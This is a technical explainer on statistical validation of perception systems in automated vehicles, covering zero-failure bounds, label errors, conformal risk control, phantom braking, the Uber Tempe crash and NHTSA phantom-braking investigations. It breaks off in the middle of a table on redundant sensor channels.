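When a system passes a full-detection test, the number of encounters in the test largely determines how high its miss rate on the road could still be. The calculation is simple if the encounters are independent and resemble those on the road, though neither assumption is ever quite true.

### The zero-failure bound

If a system misses a share $m$ of critical objects, its probability of getting through $n$ independent encounters without a miss is

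$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-m)^n$$

A system that misses 1 percent of objects would pass a test of 300 encounters only 4.9 percent of the time, and a worse system would pass even less often. An evaluator who sees a pass can therefore rule out a miss rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for $m$ gives the general bound:

$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

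The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same rule to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications so far.

| Encounters without a miss | 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |
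| 545 million | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The last row is Lala's limit for a driverless car in difficult conditions. At Lala's rate of 100 critical decisions an hour, 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need about a year and a half to collect 545 million encounters, and someone would have to check every one for misses. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock found a similar problem with counting deaths. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

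If a system has no misses in 300 encounters, the 1 percent upper bound on its miss rate is a worst case at 95 percent confidence, and the true rate may well be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds this pessimism. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses a multiplier of 3.0 for 95 percent confidence and 9.2 for 99.99 percent, so the stricter test needs only about three times as many encounters.

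The bound also applies only to the mix of objects in the test. If 20 of the 300 encounters involve cyclists, the bound for cyclists alone is 13.9 percent. Salay and colleagues had only 67 frames of crowded scenes. Their lidar detector missed the car ahead in 4.5 percent of those frames and 5.2 percent of uncrowded ones. But because the crowded sample was so small, the 99 percent upper bound was higher for crowded scenes (11.0 percent) than for uncrowded ones (6.7 percent).

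### The developer's chance of passing

A developer faces the opposite risk, that a good system fails by bad luck. With a true recall of $p$, the chance of passing is $p^n$:

| True recall | 300 encounters | 1,000 encounters | 3,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.999% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |

Completing 1,000 encounters with no misses shows that a system's miss rate is below 0.3 percent, but a system with a miss rate of 0.1 percent usually fails this test. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a system needs a miss rate of about 0.01 percent, which is 28 times lower than the test can demonstrate. This ratio is the same for any large number of encounters. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) describes the chance of passing as the power of a statistical test,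 which a developer can calculate before choosing the number of encounters.

Allowing retakes raises a system's chance of passing. If each attempt uses 1,000 new encounters, a system with 99.9 percent recall has a 75 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A system that misses 0.3 percent of objects should fail a single attempt 95 percent of the time, but it has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten. The evaluator therefore needs a record of every attempt, including the failed ones.

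Extending a failed test has a similar effect. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, examine the zero-failure rule in ISO 21448, which sets a test distance for needless braking by an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system. They say that if the car brakes needlessly before reaching that distance, the tester has to start a new test, because extending the old one would let too many bad systems pass.

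### Rules that forgive a failure

Some tests repeat the same situation several times and allow a few failures. If each run succeeds independently with the same probability, the rules compare as follows:

| Chance of success per run | One run | At least 5 of 7 | All 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 23% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 70% | 65% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 48% |
| 99% | 99% | over 99.9% | 93% |

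Requiring five successes in seven runs separates good systems from poor ones better than a single run does. A system that succeeds 90 percent of the time becomes more likely to pass, while one that succeeds half the time becomes less likely to. If all seven runs must succeed, the 90 percent system fails more often than it passes. This is partly why the number of runs in braking tests is disputed.

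None of these rules can show that failures are rare. With 95 percent confidence, seven successes in seven runs show only that the system succeeds at least 65 percent of the time, and five successes in seven lower that bound to 34 percent.

In larger tests, an evaluator can allow misses without weakening the evidence by making the test longer. Betschinske and colleagues give the formula. If the evaluator accepts up to $k$ misses, the number of encounters has to be large enough that

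$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!} \leq 0.05 \qquad \text{with } \lambda = n\,m_{\max}$$

To show a miss rate below 1 percent, the evaluator can choose any of these tests:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing with 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 74% |
| 1 | 475 | 92% |
| 2 | 630 | 97% |
| 3 | 776 | 99% |

A system with 99 percent recall has about a 5 percent chance of passing each of the four tests. The test that allows no misses is the shortest, but it rejects a quarter of the systems that miss only one object in a thousand.

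The evaluator has to choose the row before the test starts. Suppose the evaluator instead extends the test to 475 encounters, where one miss is acceptable, whenever a system misses one object in the first 300. A system with a 1 percent miss rate would then pass 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

### Counting earlier evidence

An evaluator usually knows something about a system before the test, such as how earlier versions performed. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the test result. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use a cautious version in which assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, and the calculation assumes the least favourable case that fits those beliefs. For a test without failures, their result is

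$$\text{confidence} = \frac{a(1-t)^n}{a(1-t)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

where $b$ is the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out, $t$ a stricter engineering target, and $a$ the assessor's confidence before the test that the system meets that target.

In their example of a monitor that decides whether a car must intervene, $a$ is 90 percent and $t$ is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. With these values, ruling out a miss rate above Lala's 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ takes about 139 million encounters without a miss, a quarter of the 545 million. The reduction comes entirely from the assessor's initial confidence, since with $a$ at 50 percent the number is 546 million.

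*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests basing the initial confidence on how many similar systems, tested in a similar way, turned out to have no safety faults. There are few driverless systems to compare, so 90 percent confidence in a failure rate of one in nine billion would be very hard to defend.

A single miss also adds far more to the testing needed under this method. Salako and Muhammad assume that even a good system has at least a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of each kind of failure. With their formula and that value, one miss raises the number of encounters needed from 139 million to about 3 billion. In the least favourable case, a system that meets its target almost never misses anything, so a miss is strong evidence that the system does not meet it. If the assessor sets no minimum chance of a miss in particular, no number of later successes restores the lost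 confidence.

### Similar scenes

The zero-failure bound assumes that encounters are independent, but test recordings often show many similar ones. Fifty pedestrians filmed at one crossing on one afternoon have the same light, background and season, so a system that detects the first will probably detect the rest.

Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (g-1)\rho}$$

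Here $g$ is the number of encounters per recording and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same recording. If 1,000 encounters come from 20 recordings of 50 each, a correlation of only 0.1 makes them equivalent to about 169 independent encounters and raises the bound from 0.3 to roughly 1.8 percent. If every encounter in a recording has the same result, the 1,000 encounters are equivalent to 20 independent ones, and the bound is 13.9 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also finds, in its example of road testing, that allowing for more dependence requires more tests.

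Encounters within a recording tend to be correlated, so more recordings usually provide more evidence than longer ones. An evaluator who cannot estimate the correlation could count all encounters at the same location on the same day as one.

Independence matters even more when developers use redundancy to shorten a test. Suppose a car has two perception channels, such as camera and lidar, and misses an object only if both do. If their misses are independent, the pair meets Lala's limit when each channel has a miss rate of at most 7.4 × 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating that rate takes about 50,000 encounters without a miss for each channel, compared with 545 million if the pair is tested as a whole. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 allows such arguments but that the developer has to show that the channels don't share causes of failure.

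If both channels miss the same pedestrian in one encounter per million, the pair is already far above Lala's limit, and a test of 50,000 encounters would almost certainly not include such a miss. Showing directly that shared misses are rare enough would again take hundreds of millions of encounters.

### Objects missing from the ground truth

A test can record a miss only if the ground truth contains the object. If the annotators overlooked a pedestrian and the detector did too, the test records no miss.

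Public driving datasets often leave objects unlabeled. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel KITTI and Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes. Annotators marked every object they could see, others added any that were missing, and at least 11 people judged the class of each object. Experts then searched a sample of the images for objects missing from the old and new labels.

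| | Cityscapes | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible objects missing from the original labels | 11.1% | 41.5% |
| Visible objects still missing from the new labels | 3.8% | 11.6% |
| Missing from the original labels, counting only clear objects at least 40 pixels tall (relative to the number of original labels) | 3.6% | 2.4% |

The 41.5 percent figure overstates the problem because it includes objects in areas that KITTI deliberately marks as "don't care". The last row is more relevant to a gate, since the objects closest to the car look large, but it may leave out some critical objects. In KITTI's images, a 1.7-metre pedestrian is 40 pixels tall at about 31 metres. That is slightly more than the 26 metres a car needs to stop from 50 km/h in the earlier example, but far less than the 83 metres it needs from 100 km/h.

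Even a small share of missing labels can hide a miss rate above the statistical bound. The last row represents 2,229 unlabelled objects in Cityscapes. If a detector found every labelled object but only half of these, its true miss rate would be about 1.7 percent, although the test would show no misses. A larger test with labels of the same quality wouldn't reveal the problem. Detectors probably miss unlabelled objects more often than labelled ones, because what makes an object hard for people to spot, such as being partly hidden, often makes it hard for a detector too.

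Wrong labels can also make a good system fail. Penquitt and colleagues found badly placed boxes around large, clear objects, equal to 2.1 percent of the original labels in Cityscapes and 5.5 percent in KITTI. A correctly placed detection may not match such a label, and the evaluator then counts a miss. Evaluators can catch these cases by checking every recorded miss by hand. But if they check only the misses, corrections can only improve the system's result, so they should also look for unlabelled objects, at least in a random sample of the images.

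Software can help with that search, but not enough to replace it. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that at least 18 percent of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that its semi-automated method missed up to 66 percent of the errors. It also warns that careless correction can introduce more errors than it removes.

Label errors are a bigger problem for a pass/fail test than for ranking detectors. Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels changed detectors' scores but left their order largely the same, presumably because the errors affect all detectors in similar ways. In this test, a detector must find every safety-critical object to pass, so one wrong label can change the result.

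### Repeated use of the same test

The bound assumes that the developer had no access to the test encounters while building the system. Suppose a system misses 1 percent of objects and fails a test of 1,000 encounters with ten misses. The developer adds those ten objects to the training data, and the system then passes the same test. The formula now gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent. But if the system only learned to detect those ten objects, it still misses about 1 percent of new ones.

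*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) explains that, in theory, someone who deliberately exploits the scores of earlier models on a test of $N$ examples can inflate the score of the $i$-th model by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{i/N}$. For the tenth model on a test of 1,000 examples, that is about ten percentage points.

Tuning on the test set seems to do much less damage in ordinary research. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) calls it common practice. The paper also reports that accuracy on new test sets fell by 3 to 15 percent for the image collection CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 percent for ImageNet, mainly because the new images differed from the old ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that the models with the best scores on the old sets also did better on the new ones.

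Those studies offer only weak reassurance about a pass/fail test because they measured average accuracy, and fixing ten images barely changes an average over thousands. In a full-detection test, the same ten fixes can turn a fail into a pass. The evaluator should keep the test data secret and use new encounters for each attempt. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, using that round's set only for development.

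### Roads unlike the test

A test in one city is weaker evidence about a system's safety in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much weaker in an example where a car moves to a new area. The assessor wants to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 and is 90 percent confident that the system does no worse in the new area, where difficult situations are rarer. Even so, 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old area count for only about as much as 120 in the new one. After 200 successful scenarios in the new area, adding the old results raises the assessor's confidence that the target is met from 84 to 90 percent.

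The figure of 120 depends on the assumed beliefs, so it doesn't apply generally. It does suggest that developers can't simply add up successes from different places. If the new roads were harder than the old ones, the old results could be even weaker evidence.

### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

So far, the confidence threshold has been fixed. Suppose the developer instead sets it at the lowest confidence score that any of the $n$ critical objects received, so the system misses none of them. If a new object comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $n+1$ scores. The system misses the new object if its score ranks last, which has a probability of $1/(n+1)$. With 999 objects, that is one in 1,000.

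Tuning a single threshold is therefore much less harmful than retraining on the test objects. The zero-failure bound still holds as long as the encounters are independent and the car uses the same threshold on the road.

Conformal risk control extends this idea to tests that allow some misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced it as a way to adjust a trained model so that its expected error stays within a chosen limit. For an object detector, it works as follows:

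1. Collect $n$ labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each image $i$ and threshold $\tau$, calculate the loss $L_i(\tau)$, the share of the image's real objects that the detector misses.
3. Choose a budget $\alpha$, the largest acceptable average loss.
4. Lower the threshold until the average loss, with a small correction, fits the budget:

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\right) \leq \alpha$$

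5. Use the highest threshold that satisfies this condition.

The added 1 is the loss on a future image in which the detector misses everything. If the average loss over all $n+1$ images is at most $\alpha$ even in that case, it is at most $\alpha$ whatever the next image contains. Because the next image is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, its expected loss is also at most $\alpha$.

With 999 images and a budget of 1 percent, the average loss on those images may be at most 0.9 percent. The smallest budget the method can guarantee is $1/(n+1)$, which requires no misses. Meeting Lala's limit would take about 182 million images, a third of the 545 million, because the guarantee is weaker. The guarantee limits only the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so a particular set of images may produce a threshold that misses more than the budget allows.

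When its assumptions hold, the method keeps the average miss rate within a chosen limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to a model that lists which of 80 kinds of object a photograph shows. With the limit set at 10 percent, the model missed 9.96 percent on average over 1,000 random splits of the data.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) extended the method to object detectors in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*. They first set the confidence threshold, then enlarged the boxes and listed several possible classes for each object to keep errors of position and class within budgets too. On everyday photographs, with a budget of 2 percent for the threshold step, the DETR detector had a loss of 1.8 percent and kept about 19 boxes per image. But this loss only compares the number of boxes with the number of real objects, so three boxes around parked cars would satisfy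 it in an image of three pedestrians. A pass/fail test would need a loss that also depends on where the boxes are.

The guarantee requires that lowering the threshold never increases the loss. A lower threshold keeps more boxes, and the extra boxes can break this condition by changing which box the evaluator matches to which object. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a standard fix, which replaces the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any lower one. This restores the guarantee, but the chosen threshold may be lower than necessary.

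The most important assumption for driving is exchangeability, meaning that the new image could equally well have been one of the calibration images. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested what happens when the weather or light changes. They allowed a general-purpose detector, YOLOv8x, to miss up to 20 percent of objects. With a threshold set on clear days, it missed 28 to 36 percent at night. With a single threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand, it missed 25 percent in fog.

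Setting a separate threshold for each condition brought the misses back within the limit. This led to 1.6 to 6.2 phantom detections per image in fog, rain, snow and sand, but 43 to 117 at night. The car would also have to identify the current condition, and the software Taylor and colleagues tried for this could not reliably identify fog.

The detector had no special training for these conditions, and the test counted distant objects as well as critical ones, so a driverless car should do much better. Still, 11 to 18 percent of the objects never received a score of at least 0.001, the lowest the researchers considered. Lowering the threshold can't recover an object for which the detector proposes no box.

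## How fewer misses lead to phantom detections and needless braking

Taylor and colleagues kept misses within their limit at night only by accepting dozens of phantom detections per image. Any developer who lowers the detection threshold to catch the last few objects faces the same trade-off. Phantom detections become dangerous when the car brakes for them, because the vehicle behind may not stop in time.

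### Why no threshold is perfect

A detector scores everything in view that might be an object. Suppose its raw scores for real objects form a bell curve centred on 4, and its scores for shadows, reflections and other harmless clutter form one centred on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates objects from clutter perfectly:

| Threshold | Real objects missed | Clutter reported as objects |
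|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 16% |
| 0 | 0.003% | 50% |

As the threshold drops, each additional real object found brings more phantom detections than the one before. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 finds only about one more real object in 760, but turns another third of the clutter into phantom detections.

Bell curves never reach zero, so this detector would have to report everything to guarantee no misses on the road. On a finite test, a higher threshold can still give full recall.

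The trade-off applies to a fixed detector. A better detector can reduce both kinds of error because its score curves for real objects and clutter lie farther apart. If real objects scored 6 on average, a threshold of 3 would miss 0.13 percent of them and report 0.13 percent of the clutter, a combination the weaker detector can't achieve at any threshold.

### When the car should brake

How low the threshold should go depends on what each error costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an obstacle is really there, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of driving into it, and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of braking for nothing. Braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and driving on has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Braking is the cheaper choice if

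$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing an obstacle and braking needlessly are equally bad, the car should brake when an obstacle is more likely than not. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the car should brake when the probability of an obstacle is above about 0.1 percent. This threshold approaches zero as the harm assigned to a miss approaches infinity. Perception software can hardly ever rule out an obstacle completely, so a car that treated a miss as infinitely bad would brake all the time and never get anywhere.

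The probability $p$ also depends on how rare obstacles are. In the example above, an object and a piece of clutter are equally likely to score 2. If clutter is 1,000 times as common as objects, something that scores 2 has about a 0.1 percent chance of being real. A threshold of 2 is therefore right if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, even though the detector then reports about 23 phantoms for each real object it finds.

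If a miss is a million times as bad as a phantom detection, the best threshold falls to about 0.27. The miss rate drops from 2.3 to 0.01 percent, but the detector mistakes 39 percent of the clutter for objects, or about 390 phantoms for each real object.

For simplicity, the rule assumes that braking always prevents the collision and that the car can only brake or drive on, when it could also slow down gently while it collects more data. The rule also treats $C_{\text{false}}$ as constant, but hard braking is much riskier with a truck close behind than on an empty road. A confidence score of 0.1 can be read as a 10 percent probability only if the developer has checked that about one in ten boxes with that score is real.

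### Phantoms per hour

A low error rate per image can still mean frequent errors on the road. At ten images a second, a car processes 36,000 images an hour. At SMIRK's limit of 0.1 percent, 36 of those images would contain a phantom detection.

Real emergencies are far rarer than phantom detections. Suppose a car meets one emergency every 500 hours of driving and collects 18,000 images with phantoms in that time. If one in 1,000 of those images led to braking, the car would brake needlessly 18 times for each time it had to. To keep needless braking as rare as necessary braking, no more than one in 18 million of all its images could trigger it.

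The risk of needless braking depends on how the 36 images are spread over the hour. If the errors were independent, the car would get phantoms in two successive images about once in 28 hours, and in three successive images about once in three years of non-stop driving. A tracker that waited for three successive detections would discard almost all of them. But a shadow that resembles an object in one image will probably resemble one in the next. If one shadow caused the phantoms in all 36 images, the phantom would last 3.6 seconds, long enough for the car to brake hard.

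### How much braking each error would cause

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, by Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues at the University of Freiburg and Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, measures errors by the braking they would require. For each frame with a phantom detection, the researchers calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid reaching the phantom:

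$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t)}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the car is closing in, $R$ the distance and $t$ the reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. A car travelling at 8 metres per second towards a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead would have to brake at 1.4 m/s². The False Speed Reduction (FSR) combines the frames:

$$\text{FSR} = \text{duration of the phantom} \times \text{average } a$$

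The average covers only the frames that require braking. A long-lasting phantom can score higher than a brief one, even if it requires gentler braking. In one scene, a phantom that required braking at 1.46 m/s² over 24 frames had an FSR of 17.5 m/s, while another that required 6.4 m/s² over three frames had an FSR of 9.5 m/s. This ranking is a questionable measure of danger, because a sudden hard stop gives the driver behind less time to react than a long, gentle one.

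The researchers score each miss by its Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR), the hardest braking the self-driving car would have needed in any frame of the miss. The full calculation allows for the missed object's own acceleration, but for a stopped car it reduces to the formula above. A miss scores low if it ends while the stopped car is still far away. At 50 km/h, the self-driving car would have to brake at 2.7 m/s² if the stopped car is 40 metres away, 4.6 at 25 metres and 8.9 at 15 metres.

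Kaul and colleagues tested three detection and tracking systems on two sets of recordings: nuScenes, with two labelled frames a second, and Argoverse 2, with ten. A detection counted as a hit if it was within 2 metres of a real object's centre. They grouped the errors on one object into a single track, and called a miss critical at an MDR of at least 4 m/s² and a phantom critical at an FSR of at least 2.5 metres per second. The results for cars were:

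| Recordings | System | Missed tracks (critical) | Phantom tracks (critical) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | AB3DMOT | 3,252 (696) | 36,239 (4,816) | 0.70 |
| nuScenes | CenterPoint | 3,554 (764) | 40,172 (3,468) | 0.67 |
| nuScenes | BEVFusion | 3,865 (919) | 3,440 (454) | 0.60 |
| Argoverse 2 | AB3DMOT | 9,074 (2,024) | 56,614 (312) | 0.54 |
| Argoverse 2 | CenterPoint | 8,162 (1,560) | 108,054 (372) | 0.60 |
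| Argoverse 2 | BEVFusion | 8,617 (1,827) | 7,490 (100) | 0.56 |

On nuScenes, BEVFusion had about a tenth as many phantom tracks as AB3DMOT but 32 percent more critical misses. On Argoverse 2 it had fewer of both than AB3DMOT, which is possible because they are different detectors. BEVFusion uses cameras as well as lidar, while the other two use lidar alone. But all three ran at a confidence threshold of 0.1, which may be strict for one detector and lenient for another, so some of the differences could disappear at other thresholds.

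Counting phantoms can also be misleading. CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT on nuScenes, but they were shorter-lived or required less braking, and their total FSR was about a third lower.

### A 19-second phantom and a 16-second miss

The measures score lasting errors very differently. In one nuScenes recording, AB3DMOT tracked a phantom object 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. No single frame required braking harder than 1.6 m/s², but the FSR reached 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). Values above 5 m/s fall into the worst of the four severity classes.

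In an Argoverse 2 recording, BEVFusion missed a real vehicle almost straight ahead in the same lane for about 16 seconds. The MDR was only 2.4 m/s², below the critical limit. It stayed low because the recording car, which BEVFusion wasn't driving, slowed down and stopped behind the vehicle. A car that relied on BEVFusion's detections might not have slowed at all. An MDR calculated from a recording can therefore make a dangerous miss look moderate.

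Kaul and colleagues report that 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below their criticality thresholds. Their detailed figures are slightly inconsistent. They class 70 to 84 percent of the misses on nuScenes as safe (an MDR below 2 m/s²), yet their track counts put only 68 to 79 percent below the critical limit of 4 m/s². Either way, most errors would have required little braking. A full-detection gate that covered every object would fail a system for these errors too, but the 16-second miss is a reason not to dismiss them all as harmless.

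Not all errors above the thresholds are dangerous. Before scoring an error, the researchers check whether the self-driving car and the object could collide within five seconds if either changed speed or direction. This filter ignores lanes and kerbs, and about 90 percent of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were off the self-driving car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. With a tighter filter that follows one predicted path for each vehicle, critical misses across all three systems, including trucks, fell from 2,946 to 47. Critical phantoms fell from 12,562 to 99. However, the tighter filter may discard real dangers, such as a car that is about to swerve.

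FSR also isn't the speed a car would lose. The highest value for a phantom car was 200 metres per second (720 km/h), which corresponds to 20 seconds of braking at the maximum of 10 m/s². Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors worth a closer look, but say they are not suitable for safety certification.

### How Uber limited false alarms

To guard against false alarms, Uber programmed the Tempe car to delay braking for one second, which the NTSB calls "action suppression". The delay began whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over in that time, but the software gave no alert when the delay began.

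If the car could no longer avoid the collision within those limits after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman.

Under the cost rule, it is less harmful for the software to hold back from braking when an attentive operator can still brake. Uber's design relied on the operator to do so but gave her almost no warning, and she was looking down.

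A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that removing the one-second wait alone would have made little difference, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the woman. It could physically brake at about 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force at once. Braking immediately at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 17 mph. With the limit on how quickly braking could increase, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

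In Volvo's simulation of the crash, its own automatic emergency braking system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It usually avoided the collision because slowing the car gave the woman time to walk past. The comparison suggests that even a late detection can prevent a death if the car brakes hard.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake up to its limit even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber also made the software keep an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, which helps prevent misses without lowering the threshold for braking.

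Uber had reason to worry about the traffic behind its cars. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Phantom detections did not necessarily cause these rear-end collisions, since drivers also run into cars that are waiting at a light or braking for good reason.

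### Phantom-braking complaints against Tesla and Honda

Cars with driver assistance provide much more evidence about needless braking, although most of it consists of complaints. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has investigated the problem in several models:

| | Tesla Model 3 and Y | Honda CR-V and Accord | Honda Insight and Passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 695,000 | about 3 million | 295,125 |
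| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 | 1,294 | 106 |
| Complaints that mention a crash | 0 | 31 | 3 |
| Complaints that mention an injury | 0 | 50 | 3 |
| Status | closed June 2026 | upgraded April 2024 | upgraded January 2025 |

The Tesla investigation covered 2021 and 2022 model-year cars that slowed unexpectedly while adaptive cruise control or a more advanced driving feature was on. It did not cover AEB. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road and no vehicle ahead in their lane. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

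NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports of needless braking, including Tesla's own records, and found no crash or injury among them. The FSR scale would rate a speed loss of 10 to 20 mph (4.5 to 8.9 metres per second) as critical or worse. This suggests that the scale is a poor guide to crash risk when a driver can override the braking by pressing the accelerator, which no one can do in a driverless car.

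Tesla switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA found that some of the data fitted that change. The switch is a plausible cause of needless braking, since radar can help to tell a shadow from an obstacle, but NHTSA did not establish that it was the cause. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in early 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but complaints had also risen with a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so some of the decline could reflect fading publicity. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little demonstrated hazard, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists.

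The Honda investigations concern AEB itself. Combining complaints with Honda's own reports, NHTSA found 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents involving the CR-V and Accord that "may relate" to needless braking. CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported* reports 2,876 consumer complaints, but that is probably the total from all sources. For the Insight and Passport, NHTSA counted 475 reports in all and three injury incidents, with a total of eight injuries.

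NHTSA upgraded both Honda cases to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. GearCrushers' *Honda sued over phantom braking in CR-V and Accord* reports that the CR-V and Accord case was still open shortly before a related trial. Neither case appears to have led to a recall so far.

In July 2026, Honda announced a software update for 2018–20 Accords and 2017–19 CR-Vs, only some of the model years under investigation. In the original version of its *Product Update* (2026), Honda said the reason was "software programming issues" that could cause unexpected deceleration. A week later, Honda replaced it with a version saying the update was meant to "enhance driver experience".

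Owners had also sued Honda over the braking system in these cars. Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda* reports that Honda conceded the system was imperfect but argued that it was not defective, and that the jury found for Honda. The verdict resolved a liability claim and is little help in estimating how often the cars brake needlessly.

### What complaints can and cannot measure

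A driver's complaint doesn't show what the perception system detected. A car that brakes for no visible reason may have detected a phantom, a real object that the driver overlooked, or a real object that was never going to be in its path. In the last case, the braking is a false alarm even though the object is real, and a better detector might not prevent it. Honda told NHTSA that some customers may have misunderstood the system's limits, while many owners said dealers could not reproduce the problem or called it normal. To confirm a phantom detection, investigators would need the sensor data from the moment of braking.

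The counts are also uncertain. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the notice that opened the Tesla investigation, lists 354 complaints, but the closing document gives the number at that time as 314. Many incidents never reach the regulator. Tesla's records contained about 22 times as many reports as NHTSA had received from owners, and some drivers presumably told nobody.

Needless braking can also lead to more missed obstacles. The Miami Herald points out that Honda owners can switch off automatic emergency braking with a button. A driver who does so because of false alarms also loses that protection when a real pedestrian steps out, and a test of the detector's recall would not show this.

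These numbers are not good enough to estimate $C_{\text{false}}$ for the braking rule. About 2.4 percent of the CR-V and Accord complaints mention a crash, but owners are much more likely to report needless braking if it caused one, so the share of all needless stops that end in a crash is probably far lower. An estimate would require a count of all needless stops, including harmless ones that no one reported.

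## Designs that cut misses without multiplying false alarms

Lowering the confidence threshold reduces misses but adds phantom detections. A second sensor or a later frame can reduce both, because it adds information that one detector can't get from one image. Gentler braking instead makes a wrong reaction less harmful. Each method takes time, costs money or reduces comfort, and still leaves some misses.

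### Acting on one report or waiting for two

Suppose a car has two channels, such as a camera and a lidar, each with its own detector. Channel $i$ misses a share $m_i$ of objects and reports a phantom in a share $f_i$ of images. If the errors are independent and the car acts when either channel reports an object, its error rates are

$$m_{\text{either}} = m_1 m_2 \qquad\qquad f_{\text{either}} = f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$$

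If it acts only when both channels report the object, they are

$$m_{\text{both}} = m_1 + m_2 - m_1 m_2 \qquad\qquad f_{\text{both}} = f_1 f_2$$

Each rule improves one error rate and worsens the other. With three channels, a car can improve both by acting when any two agree. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* gives the general formula for $n$ equally good channels, of which at least $k$ must report the object:

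$$P(\text{detected}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} (1-m)^j\, m^{n-j}$$

If each channel misses 1 percent of objects and reports phantoms in 0.1 percent of images, the rules compare as follows:

| The car acts on | Misses | Images with phantoms |
|---|---|---|
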